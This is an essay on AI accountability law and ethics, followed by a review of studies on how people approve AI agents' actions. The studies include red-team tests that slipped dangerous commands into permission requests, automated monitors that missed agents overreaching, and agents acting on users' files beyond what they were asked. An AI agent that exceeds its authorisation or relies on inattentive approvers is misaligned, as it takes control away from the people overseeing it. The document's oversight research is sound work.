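In *AI4People* (2018), Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed five principles for AI. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added explicability because they thought people couldn't apply the other four to a system without knowing how it works. For example, someone deciding whether to hand a choice to an AI needs to know how the AI would act in her place. A year later, in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Josh Cowls expressed explicability as two questions, "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

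The hospital can answer the question about responsibility in all three versions of the case by naming someone. It can also say how the AI works, if the question is about the system in general. Even in version three, an engineer can explain that the AI is a network trained on past patients' records to predict which drug will cure a new patient. But that doesn't explain why the AI chose B for this patient. If the question is about that decision, the hospital can answer it only in version one.

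The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles call on those who build and run AI systems to "foster a general understanding" of what the systems can and can't do. Affected people should also get plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". Providing that information isn't feasible in version three, so the hospital doesn't have to do it. The 2019 wording didn't put this condition on the duty, although it already limited the whole principle to what was "consistent with the state of art". The condition is reasonable because people can't disclose what they don't know, but it also means that the principle requires less disclosure when a system is harder to understand.

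UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is stricter, because its definition of explainability covers how "each algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the outcome. Nobody could explain that in version three. Even the colleague in version one, who knows why the AI chose B, might not be able to say what each part of the network contributed. But the Recommendation isn't binding, and it lets the degree of explainability vary with the context.

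The Recommendation also states that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability", and that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. A hospital that makes a physician sign every order can claim to have followed both rules as easily in version three as in version one, because a human is formally responsible and formally made the decision.

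### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons before the term had an agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a philosophical definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. As Baum and colleagues explain, a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. For example, the AI that recommends B tracks the danger to the patient's life if it would have recommended the safe drug had that danger been greater.

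This could be true in version three without anyone knowing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore say the system should be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably". The hospital can partly verify this without understanding the AI. It can change a test patient's file so that B becomes riskier, or tell the system to count a death as a hundred times worse, and see whether the recommendation changes. But it can only test for reasons someone has thought of.

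It can also be hard to notice when a system ignores a reason. Baum and colleagues describe Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between "proximal" reasons, which are close to a particular action, and "distal" ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might slow down, merge and yield to pedestrians correctly but ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An AI might respond to every test result in a patient's file but not to the physician's commitment never to risk a life over a rash. Each recommendation could look sensible to her, and she might notice the pattern only after hundreds of orders.

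The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The condition has nothing to do with tracing blame back to an earlier fault. The person doesn't have to be the approver. In version one she could be the colleague, and in version three an engineer or a manager.

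It is debatable whether anyone in version three knows enough. If knowing that the AI picks the right drug 99 times in 100 is enough, the hospital can easily find someone who qualifies. If understanding what the AI can do includes knowing what kinds of patients it gets wrong, there may be nobody who qualifies, and then the system isn't under meaningful human control, even if a physician signs the decision. The stricter reading fits the definition better, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote it to prevent responsibility gaps. Neither reading requires anyone to understand why the AI chose B for this patient.

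### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies the law partly by saying that it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system made a decision, and that this makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly.

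Article 14 contains the main rules on oversight. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or without looking for any
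- "correctly interpret" the output
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The physician could do all of this without knowing why the AI chose B. She could learn the system's capacities and limitations from its record, for example that it does badly with patients who have kidney disease. It's less obvious what it takes to interpret an output correctly. Suppose the screen shows "B, 99%". She would be misinterpreting it if she thought B would clear up 99% of the rash. If she knows it means that B is the right drug for 99 out of 100 such patients, she has interpreted the output correctly in one sense, although she can't explain it.

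A strict regulator could insist that she also know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. But Article 14 requires developers to take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", and in version three no available tool reveals those facts. The strict reading would also keep a system out of hospitals even if it was the best hope for patients with a fast-moving infection. The EU may have had good reasons not to require this knowledge, but without that requirement, compliance with Article 14 is no evidence that anybody understood the order.

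The duty also only requires making understanding possible. Overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do what the list describes. The hospital has its own duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Neither article requires the physician to have understood an output before she signs.

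*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. Without a clear standard, organisations may settle for paperwork. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who has authority, but not whether that person was trained or had time to read the file.

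Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and for migration and border authorities. The rule makes sense for faces because two people can compare the photographs. In version three of the hospital case, two physicians could sign the approval, but neither could tell whether B or C is the cure.

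None of these oversight duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assess creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital could therefore install the AI in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never come under Article 14. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

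The Omnibus also weakened a broader duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### When a human counts as involved

Data protection laws raise the different question of whether a human approver made the decision at all. If the approver did, special protections against automated decisions usually don't apply, so a bank has an incentive to argue that its loan officer was really involved.

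Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a bank relies on consent or a contract to make such decisions, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the result. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a decision avoids counting as solely automated only if human oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and the person responsible has "the authority and competence to change the decision". That person should also consider all the relevant data.

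The physician has the authority to change the order, and she is competent to do so if the patient withdraws consent or turns out to have an allergy. But she could switch from B to C only by guessing, and it would be odd to call that competence. In version one, she can fix this by asking her colleague. In versions two and three, whether her involvement is meaningful depends on how much of the decision she must be competent to change, and the guidelines contain no standard for that.

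The EU's Court of Justice considers how far people rely on an automated system, not only who signs the decision. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency scored her. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but almost always follows the score. This makes the test harder to satisfy with paperwork.

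In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court also strengthened people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. It held that they are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That is close to being able to say what would follow if the facts were different, which is part of understanding.

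In version three of the loan case, the bank could find some of these differences by trial and error. It could rerun the application with a higher income and discover that the system would have approved it. This would help the applicant, but it wouldn't show whether his postcode had stood in for his race. Article 22 may also leave out people who need an explanation. Mike (2026) argues that not being selected in a single transaction isn't a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, whereas being flagged or downranked is, because it changes a person's standing in a system and their future opportunities. Mike concludes that explanations are legally necessary for contesting decisions, but not sufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

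The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that came into force on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about which cases count.

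The UK now allows most solely automated decisions if there are safeguards, but it keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health data. These limits apply to the hospital only if the physician's signature doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In that case, the hospital will usually need the patient's explicit consent or a narrow legal exception. The Act doesn't specify whether the physician can be meaningfully involved in a choice between B and C that she can't assess.

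California's regulations are more specific. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to "interpret and use" the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

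The physician can do these things in all three versions if interpreting an output means knowing what it recommends and how reliable it is. She can read the file, find nothing that helps her choose between B and C, and sign. (In practice, California's privacy law exempts much medical information and most of the data that banks gather from people applying for personal loans, so the rules are more likely to affect a manager who approves a system's rejection of a job applicant.)

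### What a hospital can satisfy on paper

The table gives the most natural reading of each requirement for a case in which the AI has a good, well-documented record and the physician has learned what its outputs mean.

| Requirement | Who must understand, and what | Version one | Version two | Version three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4People: explicability | Not specified; how the AI works | Met | Met for the system, not the decision | Met for the system, not the decision |
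| OECD: information about an output | The patient; the factors or logic, where feasible | Met if the colleague explains | Unclear, since it could become feasible | Doesn't apply, because not feasible |
| UNESCO: explainability | Not specified; how each part of the algorithm contributes | Doubtful | Not met yet | Not met |
| Control: tracking | Nobody, but someone must verify that the AI responds to the right reasons | The colleague can check | Only by testing | Only by testing |
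| Control: tracing | At least one person; what the AI can do and its effects | Met | Met on a lenient reading | Met on a lenient reading |
| AI Act: Article 14 | The overseer; the system's limits and what its output means | Met | Met | Met |
| GDPR: human involvement | The approver; enough to change the decision | Met if she asks her colleague | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| UK: human involvement | Not specified | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
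| California: human involvement | The approver; how to interpret and use the output | Met | Met | Met |

Article 14 and the California test are the easiest to satisfy when nobody understands the decision, because both concern whether the approver can use the system. They also give little weight to the colleague in version one. A hospital's compliance with Article 14 doesn't depend on whether it employs someone who knows why B is right.

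Few of the requirements distinguish version two from version three, even though waiting for specialists to investigate is only worthwhile in version two. The OECD's condition does distinguish them, but it gives the hospital a reason to say that an explanation isn't feasible, since saying so is easier than paying specialists to find one.

### The missing subject

Some critics think better definitions would not fix these gaps, because the frameworks assume that someone understands the decision and takes responsibility for it.

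The political geographer Louise Amoore makes one version of this argument in *Cloud Ethics* (2020). She denies that people can give a full account of their reasons, although those who want to open up an algorithm often compare it with a person who can. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that nobody can give a complete account of themselves, because other people shaped them before they could tell their own story. An algorithm's output is also a partial account, since it depends on data about many people and on its developers' choices. Amoore therefore considers opacity a normal part of ethical life and thinks it's a mistake to look for a fully transparent author behind a decision. She would rather examine what an algorithm discards when it reduces many possibilities to a single output.

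This is good advice for the hospital, since the words "give B" don't reveal the odds or the values behind them. But human and algorithmic accounts can both be incomplete to different degrees. The colleague in version one may have no idea why he became a cautious doctor, but he can still say that B suits the patient's blood type and what he would have prescribed for a different one. The physician needs only that explanation from him, and in version three nobody can give her one.

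Another version of the argument starts from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt held that to act is to begin something new, and that people show who they are by acting and speaking in front of others. A critic could argue that, on this view, an institution can hold someone responsible only for a distinct act that she authored and that other people can judge. Without such an act, assigning responsibility would be like what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a misfire, a ceremony that has no effect because its conditions aren't met, such as a wedding at which one of the couple is already married.

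When an AI agent acts continuously, it can be hard to pick out a distinct act. Baum and colleagues say such agents produce streams of tiny actions. Each may matter little, but together they can do serious harm that may become visible only afterwards. The AI secretary that cut a student off from her supervisor did so through many small refusals, and it's hard to say which of them anyone could be responsible for.

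The hospital case is more mixed. The physician can be responsible for signing, because the signature is a distinct act of her own that the patient's family can judge. But she didn't choose B over C for any reason of her own, and in version three nobody can give the family the reasons for that choice. The hospital can properly hold her responsible for exposing the patient to a 1% risk, but not for the choice between B and C. The argument from Arendt is therefore more convincing as a warning about *what* institutions hold approvers responsible for than as a claim that approvers aren't responsible for anything.

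Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, also starts from Arendt, and from Günther Anders's idea that people can make things whose effects they can't imagine. Heilbrunn argues that organisations increasingly separate acting from comprehending. He thinks this changes the conditions under which people can exercise responsibility but doesn't abolish responsibility. Mühlhoff (2025) objects to treating the individual as the centre of ethics, because most AI depends on the collective behaviour of its users. If he is right, training the physician better wouldn't address the main problem, since she controls neither the data nor the hospital's dependence on the system.

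### The reply from bureaucracy

One reply is that institutions managed without complete understanding long before AI. A minister signs hundreds of papers she doesn't have time to understand fully, and we still hold her responsible for her department. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty AI adds, and "fatalists" for those who think the responsibility gap can't be closed.

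Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start from Max Weber's ideal government official, who carries out a superior's order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In their account, officials give up some freedom to act on their own moral views. In return, they carry little or no blame for what they do in their jobs, provided they follow the rules and remain accountable to elected politicians. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy, so an official can apply a policy properly without understanding everything behind it.

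Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility gets lost. They argue that these sinks come from badly designed technology or institutions, not inevitably from AI, and that people should regard such designs as negligent. They also think critics are too quick to call AI "necessarily opaque". A government that believes AI must be opaque may buy systems that keep no proper records, although it could have insisted on better ones.

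This is a strong reply to the view that responsibility always requires one person who understands everything. It works well for version one, where the understanding exists and the hospital only has to connect the right people. In version two, the hospital could pay specialists to investigate and make a particular manager responsible for ensuring that they do.

It works less well for version three, because an inquiry has no one to question about why the AI preferred B. In an ordinary bureaucracy, each official usually understands her own part, so an inquiry can question the engineer about the bridge and the accountant about the budget.

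Bureaucracies also depend on officials who notice problems. Schmitz and Bryson point out that no rulebook can cover every case, so officials have to interpret their instructions. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they add that officials' differing moral outlooks correct one another and allow some to question orders or blow the whistle. If hundreds of approvers sign what the same system proposes, and none can tell when it has gone wrong, the institution loses much of this protection.

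Schmitz and Bryson seem to accept part of the point, because one of their conditions for using AI is that the people whose work it supports can verify that it functions correctly. The hospital can do this for drug B by counting how many patients recover, but that method can't check an AI that ranks patients for the last intensive-care bed. Under their condition, a public hospital shouldn't use such an AI unless it finds another way to check it.

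### Liability for other purposes

Another reply is that the law often makes people pay for harm without deciding that they deserve blame. An employer usually has to compensate the victims of an employee's careless driving, even if it hired and trained the driver well. This rule gives the victim someone who can pay and encourages employers to be careful. It applies whether or not the employer authored the accident in Arendt's sense.

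The EU is extending this approach to software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI systems, without proof of fault. The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one and the victim shows that the product was probably defective. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption. A patient in version three can therefore sometimes get compensation even though nobody can explain what went wrong.

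Waltermann argues against the idea that AI systems can't be legally responsible because they aren't "real agents". The law already recognises companies as legal persons without assuming they have a conscience. But a patient's family could get compensation from a system only if it had money or insurance, and even if it were held liable, they still wouldn't know why the patient died.

This reply refutes the claim that liability always fails without an author, but it doesn't support a hospital that wants the physician to pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should often place costs on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply. In version three that is hardly ever the physician, because she can't tell which orders are bad. The manufacturer can test the system more thoroughly, and the hospital can decide which patients to use it on. If the purpose of liability is to prevent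 harm or compensate for it, it makes more sense to hold either of them liable than the person who signed.

### Which frameworks the charge affects

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of responsibility: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for a task, and owing others good reasons for one's behaviour. The argument from Arendt mainly concerns authorship, so it applies to some frameworks much more than to others.

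It largely does not apply to Article 14, which sets a duty of care with the stated aim to "prevent or minimise the risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. A physician can have a duty to watch for allergies and malfunctions without having authored the AI's recommendation. The objection to Article 14 in version three is practical, because she can prevent only the harms she can notice.

The GDPR right to contest a decision also survives, at least in part, when no human understands the decision. In a podcast that Leiden University (2026) describes, the legal scholar Melanie Fink says that humans aren't great at double-checking algorithms but can provide the "ear" that affected people are entitled to. A loan officer can listen to the applicant, correct his file and reconsider the refusal even if she didn't make it. She can't give him reasons that nobody has, but a different kind of subject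 couldn't either.

Defenders of meaningful human control can accept much of the argument from Arendt. If no human understands a system well enough to meet the tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the system isn't under control, rather than assigning responsibility to whoever is nearest. Their account isn't open to Amoore's objection because it doesn't require a person who understands the system completely.

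The charge applies to UNESCO's requirement of ultimate human responsibility, and to the accountability part of the explicability principle, if an institution meets them by recording the approver's name. UNESCO's text allows an organisation to be responsible instead of an individual, so a hospital could avoid the problem by accepting responsibility itself.

The lack of human understanding most affects the tests of human involvement, because these determine whether the law treats an approval as a human decision. Suppose a hiring manager in California knows what the system's score for a job applicant means, reads the application, finds nothing wrong with the score, and approves the rejection. The state's rules treat this as a human decision, so they give the applicant no right to an explanation of the system's logic, even though nobody knows why the company rejected him.

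## How people behave when they approve what they do not understand

Observation and experiment can show whether approvers such as the hiring manager really review what they approve. Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, because their users approve or refuse actions many times a day and the software records the answers. Studies of approvers measure different things, such as attention, understanding and a sense of responsibility. Someone can pay close attention to a command without understanding it, or feel responsible for a result without having paid attention to the command or understood it.

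### Approving an AI agent's actions

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent that traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to the company's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests many users approve them by reflex. Both posts present an automated reviewer that replaces most of the requests, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

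A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without thinking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would most likely stop none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

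Users may also be careful at other moments. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, though people can reject a plan because they dislike it, without having spotted any danger. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

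Testing whether people catch dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for Anthropic, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while an automated reviewer blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

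The human reviewers stopped only six commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although people who get through 50 requests may also tend to click faster from the start.

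The study measures attention much more than understanding, because a professional who stopped to read a clearly dangerous command could presumably have seen the problem. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) readily believes that the automated reviewer beats constant requests for approval, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He also reproduces a chart caption that describes the participants as developers, although the post's text describes them as professional testers.

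Anthropic's earlier post makes more modest claims about the automated reviewer. The reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The post calls switching to the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The comparison with 13.6% therefore reflects typical approvers under typical conditions and is weak evidence of what a careful one could do.

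### When the request doesn't say enough

Some people who approve requests would not understand them even if they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and file systems, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short, ordinary-looking command can start a script, and a user who approves the command also approves everything in the script.

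These are reports of problems, so they can't show how often approval goes well. They are still relevant to the question of understanding, because the user in those 31 cases is in much the same position as the hospital manager with her software update.

People do better when a request describes the consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another had a model review the actions for them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

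The people who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and then they approved most of the requests. Each person wrote four rules, so the group had 35 people and faced 245 attempts at overreach. Of these, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with human approval. The group therefore stopped about 40% of the overreach, while Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action individually stopped roughly 60%.

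Even 40% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two aren't directly comparable, because overreach made up more than a third of what Yan's participants saw, and people who keep seeing bad requests have more reason to keep checking. Still, Yan's laypeople judging actions in plain language seem to have caught more than professionals judging commands. Yan's experiment tests whether people notice that an action exceeds their instructions, which didn't require technical knowledge.

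### Feeling vigilant

People who approve AI work are poor judges of how carefully they check it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked. One had been relying on an AI until it cited an article that didn't exist, which the participant said "snapped me out of it".

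The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded their gaze, heart rate, clicks and test results. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the defects that caused a failure, but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

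This experiment comes closer to measuring understanding than Anthropic's does, because it distinguishes people who merely looked from those who looked at the right thing. It also poses a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because a person who feels vigilant while missing the defect has no reason to think a warning about that bias applies to her.

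Experts can also defer to automated suggestions that are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%. All of them were trained to read the images without help, so they were deferring on a question they could often have answered themselves.

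### More code than anyone can review

Software companies also have colleagues check each other's work before it becomes part of the product, and AI has strained this older kind of approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of proposed code changes as AI-written.

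The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The effect on review was large:

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

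The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra changes with whatever was left of it.

He and colleagues measure traces of attention, not comprehension. A reviewer may approve a change silently after an hour of careful reading, or comment only on a spelling mistake. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, but the researchers warn that reversals miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so results at other companies may differ.

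Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether people give AI's work less scrutiny than their colleagues' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and reports that human review was less common for AI-written changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author. The problem there was that people had too much code of every kind to read, not that they approved code with less scrutiny because an AI had written it.

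### Whether visible reasoning makes people defer

Many AI systems now show the steps by which they appear to have reached an answer. The fear is that these steps make approvers feel they understand the answer without helping them understand it. Steps that did help would be an obvious remedy.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answers. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had about 25 people.

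| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full visible reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that visible reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by about seven. But each figure is based on only 100 or so judgments, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

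Another comparison in the same study is more worrying. When participants said the visible reasoning had helped them see how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Reasoning that seemed unhelpful often accompanied a wrong answer, so people's dissatisfaction with it was a useful sign of error, but their satisfaction was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

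In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for errors that researchers had put into a model's reasoning. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion were less likely to find them. This is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction, since someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree. Either way, an approver who already favors drug B is poorly suited to check the reasoning that supports it.

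In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a thinking colleague, and so like something a person *could* hand a judgment to. Whether she does so depends on whether she also believes that the system knows better than she does. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't have models give users reasons for their outputs, partly because the displayed steps may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

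That recommendation goes further than the data support, because in Palod and colleagues' experiment people who saw the reasoning judged slightly more answers correctly than those who saw nothing. It also depends on people deferring less without the reasons, but Landes, Francis and Everett found that moral advice without reasons influenced people about as much as advice with good reasons.

### How responsible approvers feel

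Institutions often want an approver so that somebody will take responsibility, but whether the approver feels responsible seems to depend on how much choice she has. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, participants saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI had disabled zero, two, four or five of the six actions. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and the researchers then asked them who was responsible.

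People left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and knew less about it. There was no significant difference between people with two, four and six actions, so even one alternative was enough to maintain their sense of responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and those with six.

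The people offered only one action made the best decisions, because the AI had removed all the bad actions. They rejected the action they were offered only 22 times in about 700 decisions, again an approval rate of about 97%. Approval was nearly always the right response here, as it may be for most requests from coding agents.

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt and had them rate their own knowledge. Participants could explain their choices, so they weren't approving something incomprehensible. The result tentatively suggests that the physician in the hospital case will feel fully responsible, because she can always prescribe drug A. If the hospital's software greyed out A and C, so that she could only sign or refuse, she would probably feel less responsible. The feeling doesn't show whether she *is* responsible in either case. Someone can feel responsible because she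 had a choice, even if she couldn't have worked out from what she knew which option was safe.

### How responsible other people think they are

Patients' families, courts and newspapers will form their own views about who is responsible. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two experiments in which 780 laypeople read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, and the hospital's IT staff and board.

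The first experiment compared three arrangements, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part in decisions once the system was running. Participants judged her almost identically in the first two but very differently in the third, presumably because she then had so little to do with the death. Ordinary observers apparently don't put great weight on the distinction between authorising a decision and being able to step in, though lawyers and scholars do.

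The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants' ratings of the IT staff and the board changed, and the researchers interpret this as blame moving up the hierarchy. Ratings of the nurse didn't change significantly, so the person nearest to the patient got no relief from blame, as the idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

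These experiments measure observers' judgments about fictional people. They don't test what the nurse understood, and because the conditions appeared together, they can't isolate the effect of nobody understanding the system. They do suggest that a hospital can't count on the public to excuse a physician because she couldn't understand the AI.

### Approval in seconds

The best-known cases outside the laboratory come from journalists. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software that sped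 up payments, and that patients had already received the care.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to go ahead. By then California law reserved decisions about medical necessity for licensed health professionals, which Cigna's doctors already were. The program's rule was simple enough that any of them could have understood how it applied to a given case by opening the file. The problem was a lack of attention, which a law about who decides can't fix unless it also specifies what that person must do first.

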